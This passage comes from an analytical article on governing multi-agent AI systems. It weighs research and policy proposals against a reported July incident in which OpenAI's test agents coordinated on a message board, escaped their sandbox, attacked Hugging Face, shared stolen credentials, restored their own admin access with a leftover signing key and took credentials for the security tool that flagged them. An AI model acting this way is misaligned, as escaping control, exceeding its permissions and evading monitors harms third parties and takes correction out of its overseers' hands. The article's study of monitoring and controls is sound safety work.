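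Wijk and colleagues state all these limits, and say that OpenAI made no undisclosed cuts that mattered to their conclusions. The limits don't weaken the evidence about what the agents wrote and did between 7 and 13 July, which comes from the agents' own messages and logs. But they leave OpenAI's claims about how rare the behaviour is, and how far its production safeguards reduce it, without an outside check. These are the claims OpenAI most needs outsiders to believe. In August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, which could lead to such a check, because a subpoena may reach records that the investigators had no right to request.

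## Proposals for governing groups of agents

OpenAI owned every agent that attacked Hugging Face and could have shut them all down, but staff who saw early signs of trouble let the tests continue. Different proposals for governing such groups would change what agents can see of each other, who assesses the group, how quickly someone can stop it, or how many agents it may contain and what each may do.

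### Choosing who sees what

An operator often can't choose whom its agents deal with, as in a marketplace open to any trader. But whoever runs the system may still be able to choose what each agent learns about the others. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tests whether that choice alone can improve a group's results.

The researchers had groups of ten agents, all copies of the small model Qwen2.5 7B, play 20 rounds of six games. The agents could not send messages. By default, each saw its own past moves and one anonymous fact about the group's last round, such as that the sum of the guesses was too high. The researchers then added links that each let one agent see another's past moves but not its earnings. They tried seven amounts of links, from none to all 90 possible, placed at random, and ran each setting 12 times.

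| Game | What each agent chooses | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | A number from 0 to 50, so that all ten add up to a hidden target | Helped |
| Exploration | A safe reward, or a costly try at an unknown option whose value everyone then learns | Helped |
| Stag hunt | A certain 12 points, or 20 if all ten agents cooperate and none otherwise | No clear effect |
| Common pot | How many of 20 points to put into a pot that benefits everyone | Harmed |
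| Common pot with a minimum | The same, but the group earns nothing from a pot below the minimum | Harmed overall |
| Crowded bar | Whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if at most 70% of the group goes | Harmed |

The common pot game shows how information can do harm. The game multiplies the pot by five and divides it equally among the ten agents, so each point an agent contributes returns half a point to that agent and five points to the group. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 100 points, and if nobody contributes, each ends with 20. But an agent that keeps its 20 points while the other nine contribute everything ends with 110.

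Agents that could see others' moves tended to copy them, except in the bar game, where they did the opposite. Copying spreads whatever the group is already doing. In the common-pot game, agents mostly gave little, so groups did best with no links. Results were less regular in the version with a minimum because agents also need to coordinate to reach it. The average score was 3,628 with no links, 3,057 with 40, about 3,570 with 70 and 2,793 with all 90.

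Ilami and Heydari conclude that operators should not let agents see everything by default. The evidence for their general rule is weaker than the total of 1,080 runs suggests. Their test of whether the effect depends on the type of game compares only six results, three for each type. There are 20 ways to split six results into two groups of three, so their p-value of 0.05 is the lowest the test can give, even if the two types separate perfectly. The bar is the only game in which agents must spread out.

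They also kept the number of links at 40 and compared four network shapes: a few agents acting as hubs, the same number of links for every agent, a well-mixed network, and a "barbell" of two clusters joined by a narrow bridge. In the three games where information did harm, the barbell always scored worst, 13 to 33% below the best shape. In the other three, the shape hardly mattered.

The barbell result is surprising because copying should spread slowly across the bridge, and theories of human cooperation predict that clusters protect cooperators. Ilami and Heydari suggest that the agents in each cluster quickly settle into the harmful habit and see too little of the rest of the group to correct it. They can't confirm this because the four networks differ in several ways.

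These experiments measure success by the agents' own points. If the agents were rival sellers, seeing each other's prices might raise their joint profits, which would count as an improvement even though customers paid more. The results also come from one small model in groups of ten, and the researchers say other models need separate tests.

The method also works only if the operator actually controls what the agents see. OpenAI meant its agents to have no links in July, but they found one in the software store. After the incident, staff removed the store from the research system, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The operator should still be able to read all the agents' work, even when the agents can't see each other's.

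### Assessing the group as a unit

An operator can test its own agents thoroughly and still be surprised by how they interact with other people's. The framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources therefore sorts groups of agents by the rules they share, from groups under one company's full authority to groups with no common rules. For each kind of failure, it lists possible controls and who could apply them. It separates controls that prevent a failure, controls that limit the damage afterwards, and tests of whether the controls work.

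The framework illustrates one failure, "destabilising dynamics", with a market for insurance or energy in which a few companies sell much the same product and many customers have agents that shop for them. When one company lowers its price slightly, a large number of agents switch to it at once. The company responds by raising its price, so the agents move to the next cheapest company, which then does the same. At first the agents are only responding to a common signal, but the sellers' reactions create a feedback loop.

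The department suggests requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting purchase, so that sellers and regulators have time to respond. It also suggests monitoring switching across the whole market, with automatic limits or pauses if too many agents act together, much like the halt that interrupted the 2010 crash. Whoever runs the market would apply both controls, and the framework lists none for this failure that a single seller or customer could apply.

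Delaying switches spreads them out only if the delay varies between agents. Suppose three insurers have 10,000 customers each, and a price cut by one makes the agents of the other 20,000 customers switch to it. If every switch takes effect after a week, the insurer has a week's warning, but all 20,000 customers still arrive together. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to a week, about 2,900 customers arrive each day. A fixed delay could also prolong the cycle, because agents would be buying based on week-old prices.

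Monitoring the whole group is most valuable when each agent looks harmless. The department cites research on German petrol stations, which found that margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to communicate, so there were no messages to inspect. Companies profit from running such programs, so they have little reason to introduce controls voluntarily.

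No company can test the whole group by itself, because it can't inspect or run its competitors' agents. The department recommends joint tests in a shared environment. If joint tests are impossible, a company can build imitations of the other agents or use copies of its own, but the results depend on how well it guesses what the others are like. A test with a few copies could also miss effects that depend on group size, such as the preference in the naming game that reversed only in groups of six or more.

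The main objection to the framework is that it can identify a control without giving anyone the power to impose it. Where agents interact without common rules, no party can require them to identify themselves or shut them all down. The department acknowledges this and adds that the infrastructure for monitoring such populations doesn't yet exist. It advises companies to treat every unfamiliar agent as potentially hostile and to limit what their own agents can do. It makes no policy recommendations, so governments still have to decide who should fill these gaps.

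The July incident also does not fit the framework well. The department writes that an organisation moves from one level of governance to another by choosing where to deploy its agents, but OpenAI's agents reached the open internet without OpenAI choosing to deploy them there. The framework does cover "substrate escape", in which an agent ends up acting outside the systems its operator governs, but it concentrates on outsiders who lure an agent away, whereas OpenAI's agents got out by themselves.

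### Stopping a group and reporting its contacts

When OpenAI published its plan in August, it was developing tools to stop tests across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. An incomplete shutdown in July shows why it needs them. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down everything using the family of models behind the attack, but later found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

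The plan also sets a new goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something suspicious in an agent's reasoning or actions. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and the team is supposed to pause the activity if it can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page.

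This would take about an hour in total. In the first three hours of the July message board, the number of agents doubled roughly every half hour, so the group could have quadrupled before anyone stopped it. But an hour would have been fast enough to limit the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents first ran commands on its servers about eleven and a half hours after they first accessed private data there.

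Another problem, besides speed, was that the staff who found the message board in June saw no need to stop the test. The new rule reverses the default, so staff need a reason to continue. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate according to their severity. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, which is what the June team saw. The plan also specifies which teams must take part and who may decide to stop a test.

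The rule will work only if false alarms are rare. If a monitor wrongly raises a serious alert in 0.5% of 20,000 daily runs, staff would face 100 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, these would take 50 hours of work. People under that load may start dismissing alerts after a glance, which would bring back the old default in practice.

Stopping the agents also doesn't remove what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate test of a different internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI therefore had to rebuild the affected systems as well as stop the runs. An emergency stop also has to be out of the agents' reach. In July, agents obtained credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm.

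The third part of the plan is more training to make agents resist manipulation through unverified channels. OpenAI doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself, and it already trains its models to work together through an official tool. If the July agents had distrusted the message board, fewer might have accepted assignments from strangers.

Such training lowers the branching number by making agents less likely to act on what they read, while closing channels lowers it by reducing the number of agents that read each message. If an agent's message reaches ten others and a fifth of them act on it, the branching number is 2. Halving either figure brings it to 1, which is still too high for the chain to shrink, but halving both brings it to 0.5.

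OpenAI has not shown how well this training works, and it would address only part of what happened. PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, went looking for help without anyone deceiving it. The false belief about the scorer also spread between agents that were apparently sincere, and an official channel could carry the same mistake. Training can also backfire. In its discussion of price collusion, the department warns that optimising agents against a monitor of their communication gives them an incentive to collude in less visible ways.

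Under OpenAI's plan, the company's monitors and staff have the duty to report. That is probably sensible for now, since almost none of the July agents considered telling a person, but an agent that has doubts also needs a way to report them.

### Fewer agents or narrower ones

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote an early book on AI agents, would rather ban large groups. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that agents need human supervision, that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that the potential for trouble seems to grow with the number of agents. Davenport cites the Hugging Face attack and reports that groups of OpenAI agents attacked the code-sharing site RubyGems in May and later entered Australian government websites.

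Davenport also draws on a Google DeepMind paper, which follows the economist Elinor Ostrom in treating ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing a shared resource. DeepMind's researchers hope that agents will monitor each other, but they admit that how to achieve this is an unsolved problem. Davenport concludes that people will have to do the monitoring, which rules out large groups.

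The number ten is a judgement, and even one agent may be too many to follow closely. Transcripts from the July incident often ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. People who supervise long tasks already rely on summaries, alerts and approval of important steps, and these methods might work for more than ten agents or fail for one.

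A ban would also have to define a group. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in July but considered them separate. On Moltbook, most participating owners seem to have a single agent. A limit per task or per owner would have missed both cases, while a limit on agents that could affect each other might cover most of the internet. A ban would also rule out work like OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which came from about 10,000 agents. Davenport calls the proof impressive but still thinks such groups are too dangerous.

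*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues for building more systems out of many agents, provided that each agent is bounded. An agent is bounded if limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions keep it from achieving all of a given set of goals perfectly. For example, a calculator is excellent at arithmetic but can't prove theorems. The limit also has to fit the agent. Limiting computing time restricts a chess program that searches ahead, but not one that looks up stored positions, which gains nothing from extra time.

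Hyland and colleagues think that narrow agents are easier to check because each has a short list of things it may read, do and produce. When something goes wrong, an operator can trace it to one component and replace it. In their example, an office assistant run as a single agent with access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication is dangerous, because a malicious page could contain instructions to send the data out. They would divide these powers between agents, and also separate making a plan from carrying it out, and proposing an action from approving it.

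This division protects the data only if the agents can't pool their powers. Suppose one agent reads the web, another reads private files and a third sends email. If they can write freely to each other, the malicious instruction can pass from the first to the second, and the data from the second to the third. The group is then as dangerous as the single agent was. To prevent this, the operator could let them exchange only fixed forms, with fields for a date or an order number but no room for instructions or copied files. In July, OpenAI's agents each had limited access too, but they used the message board to share credentials and methods.

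Hyland and colleagues discuss several objections to their own proposal. A group of simple agents can be harder to predict than one model. They answer that messages between agents are easier to read than a model's internal workings, if the operator restricts agents to channels that people can understand. They would still use general agents or people for tasks that need general ability, such as open-ended research. Useful and dangerous skills may also be impossible to separate. A coordinator with access to everything could recreate the single powerful system they want to avoid, so they suggest limiting its authority too, or using several coordinators that check each other.

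The coordinator is the hardest of these problems, because it catches errors partly by seeing every agent's work. Limiting what it sees would make it safer but probably worse at catching errors. Handing work between specialists also takes extra time and computing, which Hyland and colleagues accept in exchange for control. Most of their evidence consists of comparisons with cells, companies and markets. They have not tested the proposal directly by giving the same tasks to one general agent and to a group of limited ones, then comparing their success and the harm they cause.

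Davenport disagrees with Hyland and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Davenport limits the number of agents, while Hyland and colleagues look at what each agent can do. Davenport's limit would allow a single agent with full control of a company's computers but not a hundred agents that each sort one kind of invoice, although the single agent is clearly the greater risk. The number of agents matters more when they are capable and can communicate freely, as was the case in July.

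### Safer agents or a safer environment

All these limits depend on someone being able to impose them. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) considers what happens when nobody can. In its example, a hundred fishing boats hear a warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. Fewer may turn back next time, because the boats that ignored the warning did better. In the same way, well-behaved agents may lose out to agents that accept no limits.

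Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations whose behaviour nobody can predict by aligning each agent separately (training it to act on human values). They argue that a collection of aligned agents may still act badly as a whole, and that no real environment will contain only aligned agents. They therefore want as much investment in the rules and incentives of the shared environment as in the individual models.

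One reply is that safer models are still the main protection, because a model keeps its training in every environment, including those that nobody governs. A few companies' models also run a large share of agents, so improving one model can affect many groups at once. Bariach and Law themselves say that training safe agents remains essential and makes the whole environment safer.

The July incident supports this reply. OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Agents unwilling to cheat or use stolen credentials could have shared the same message board without attacking anyone. Individual reliability also matters for ordinary mistakes. The department cites a study of teams in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a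 small fraction of earlier errors.

But better models don't remove loops in which no agent does anything wrong. Each shopping agent in the insurance example does what its owner wants, and making it more faithful to its owner would make the switching worse. The same is true of the two booksellers' programs, which a maximum price would have stopped. Safer models probably deserve priority when a group has one owner and a dangerous task, but in a market with thousands of owners, the rules of the market matter more, because no owner can fix the problem by improving its own agent.

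In the fishing example, if a forbidden catch is worth $1,000 and the harbour authorities catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $5,000 for turning back to be more profitable. Fines work on captains because captains can't easily change their names. The department points out that agents' identities are temporary, and that dismissal or liability can't deter them. It wants an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent. Until then, an owner whose agent breaks the rules can register another.
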